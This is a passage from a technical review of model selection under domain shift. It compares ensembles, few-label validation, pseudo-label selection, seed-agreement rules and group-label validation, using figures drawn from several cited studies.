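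The first of their two remedies was to average the predictions of the checkpoints that all 13 rules picked from all the algorithms. This needs no target labels and raised accuracy on the ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 transfer to 89.0%. Averaging several unadapted models might also beat a single one, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation. Over all eleven transfers, the ensemble averaged 78.0%, about the same as the best single rule. On one X-ray transfer it scored only 55.1%, against 74.9% for the best rule, because it included poor checkpoints.

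The second remedy was to label a few target images and choose the checkpoint that did best on them. With 25 labelled patients for brain scans and 5% of the images for the other datasets, the average rose to 79.5%, still 5 points below the oracle. Salvador and colleagues found a gap of only 1 point with 100 labels. Some of the difference may be due to the oracle scoring higher by chance on small validation sets. Labelling even a small share of the images can also take a lot of work, since 1% of the largest X-ray collection is over 260 images.

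### A gap that mostly closes

Label-free selection can do much better when the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both domains. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, study this case, called covariate shift. Their candidates are versions of one flexible logistic regression that differ only in the strength of a penalty on complicated curves. The best penalty for the source may be wrong for the target, and their method chooses it as follows:

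1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train one candidate for each penalty on the first half.
3. Train a separate model on the second half, with a very weak penalty, and use it to estimate the probability of each label for every unlabelled target example. These estimates are the pseudo-labels.
4. Pick the candidate whose predictions on the target examples have the lowest loss against the pseudo-labels.

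The penalty in the third step needs to be weak because a strong one causes systematic errors in the pseudo-labels, which favour candidates that make the same mistakes. Random errors largely cancel out over many target examples. In one test, the final error was about ten times higher with a standard penalty than with the best weak one.

In Weill and Wang's synthetic experiment, each input is a number between 0 and 1, with most source data in the lower half of the range and most target data in the upper half. In the hardest version, only about 38 of the 32,000 labelled source examples fall in the upper half, where nearly all the target examples are. The method chose among 20 penalties. Weill and Wang compared it with naive selection, which uses held-out source data, and with an oracle that knows the true label probabilities for the target examples. They scored the chosen models on 10,000 new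 target examples, so the oracle's score contains no reuse effect, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

The measure is excess risk, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a model that knows the true probabilities. It was 0.1361 with naive selection, 0.0429 with pseudo-labels and 0.0265 with the oracle. The share of the gap that pseudo-labels recover is

(0.1361 − 0.0429) / (0.1361 − 0.0265) = 0.0932 / 0.1096 ≈ 85%.

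The remaining error is still about 1.6 times the oracle's. Pseudo-labels also recovered less on real data.

| Data | Measure | Naive | Pseudo-labels | Oracle | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, hardest shift | Excess risk | 0.1361 | 0.0429 | 0.0265 | 85% |
| Raisin varieties | Log loss | 0.502 | 0.428 | 0.373 | 57% |
| Lymph-node slides | Log loss | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 77% |

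The raisin dataset covers 900 raisins of two varieties. Weill and Wang created the shift by sampling on one measurement, so the relation between measurements and variety did not change. On this dataset, two established rules that reweight the source data recovered only 19% and 26% of the gap.

In the slide experiment, the candidates were checkpoints of a large image network trained on tissue patches from three hospitals and tested on another. Naive selection chose checkpoints that had trained for too long in all three runs. Pseudo-labels chose much better checkpoints, but their average log loss of 0.82 is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every patch a 50% chance of tumour. A method can close most of a selection gap and still choose a model whose probabilities are useless, though such a model may classify many patches correctly. Weill and Wang don't count this experiment as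 evidence for their theory, since differences in scanners and staining probably also change the relation between image and label.

### Tuning the selection rule itself

A selection rule can work without target labels even if they were used to design it. In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) proposes a way to set the strength of adaptation for a network that is trained on simulated cosmic-ray showers and then applied to real ones. The method trains several networks at each strength from different random seeds and selects the strength at which their predictions agree best, excluding very weak adaptation, where they agree because nothing has changed. In every simulated case he studied, the resulting error was within 25% of the lowest error found by selecting with target labels.

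Kharuk chose the rule by comparing four candidate signals with the true target error on one of those cases. The rank correlations were 1.00 for agreement between seeds, 0.77 and 0.3 for two measures of the network's internal features, and negative for stability under small changes to the input. He plausibly explains that agreement between seeds did best because a single network can be confidently and stably wrong, while separately trained networks are less likely to agree on an error. But the 25% figure comes from the simulated benchmark on which he developed the rule, so it may not hold on a new detector.

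### Group labels as a partial oracle

In research on group shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions, or the researcher cares about the group on which the model does worst. A group is often a combination of a class label and a misleading attribute, such as images of one digit in one colour. Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy and tune methods on a validation set with both group and class labels.

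An invented example illustrates how much those labels can matter. A validation set has 1,000 examples, and a shortcut fails on 50 of them.

| | 950 majority examples | 50 minority examples | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 40% |
| Model B | 94% | 80% | 93.3% | 80% |

Model A has higher average accuracy, but model B's worst-group accuracy is 40 points higher. To measure worst-group accuracy, the researcher needs to know which 50 examples belong to the minority.

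Group-labelled validation is a partial oracle. Unlike in full oracle selection, the validation examples need not come from the test set, and the groups already appear in training. But the researcher still learns which attribute is misleading and can tune on the metric used in the test. A user who doesn't know about the shortcut has neither advantage. A method that trains without group labels but tunes with them therefore still depends on them.

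Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels matter much more for model selection than for training. Balancing classes or groups by dropping or reweighting examples did as well as the best specialized methods and added no hyperparameters. If so, some of the specialized methods' apparent gains may come from the validation labels that every method shared.

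Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, are more optimistic about doing without group labels. They trained over 10,000 models using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health records. They found it "surprisingly effective" to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels. They also found that existing algorithms improve results under some kinds of shift but not others, and that raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures.

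Selecting by worst-class accuracy should work when the minority group makes up a large part of one class. If the 50 minority examples above belong to a class of 100, model A is right on 69% of that class and model B on 87%, so the rule picks B. If they are spread evenly over two classes of 500, model A scores 95.1% on both classes and model B 93.3%, so the rule picks A. Colored MNIST is like the second case, since colour misleads equally often for both classes.

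*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes a rule that could handle this case. The researchers first train a classifier to rely on the shortcut. They then group validation examples into cells by true label and by that classifier's prediction, and choose the model with the highest accuracy averaged over the cells. On Colored MNIST, if the biased classifier followed colour exactly, the rule would have the same effect as Li and colleagues' balanced validation set, so it would choose a model that uses shape, without needing group labels or test data. The rule depends on the biased classifier learning little besides the shortcut, because otherwise the cells don't match the groups.

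### Where the gain vanishes

Selecting models without target labels gives up less performance under covariate shift when some source data fall in the target's range, because a model trained on the source can then label target examples well enough to rank the candidates. In the brain-scan transfer, AD2A kept much of its gain under most label-free selection rules, but the gain from pooling nine algorithms mostly disappeared because the rules could not compare checkpoints from different algorithms.

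The gain can vanish when the relation between input and label changes, and unlabelled target data may not help. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the digit's class in 65% and 70% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 30% of the test images. A researcher with unlabelled test images could see that something had changed, but not whether shape or colour had kept its relation to the label. Pseudo-labels from a model trained on the two environments would mostly follow colour. They would match the labels of about 10% of the test images, and selecting models by them would favour the candidates that rely on colour most.
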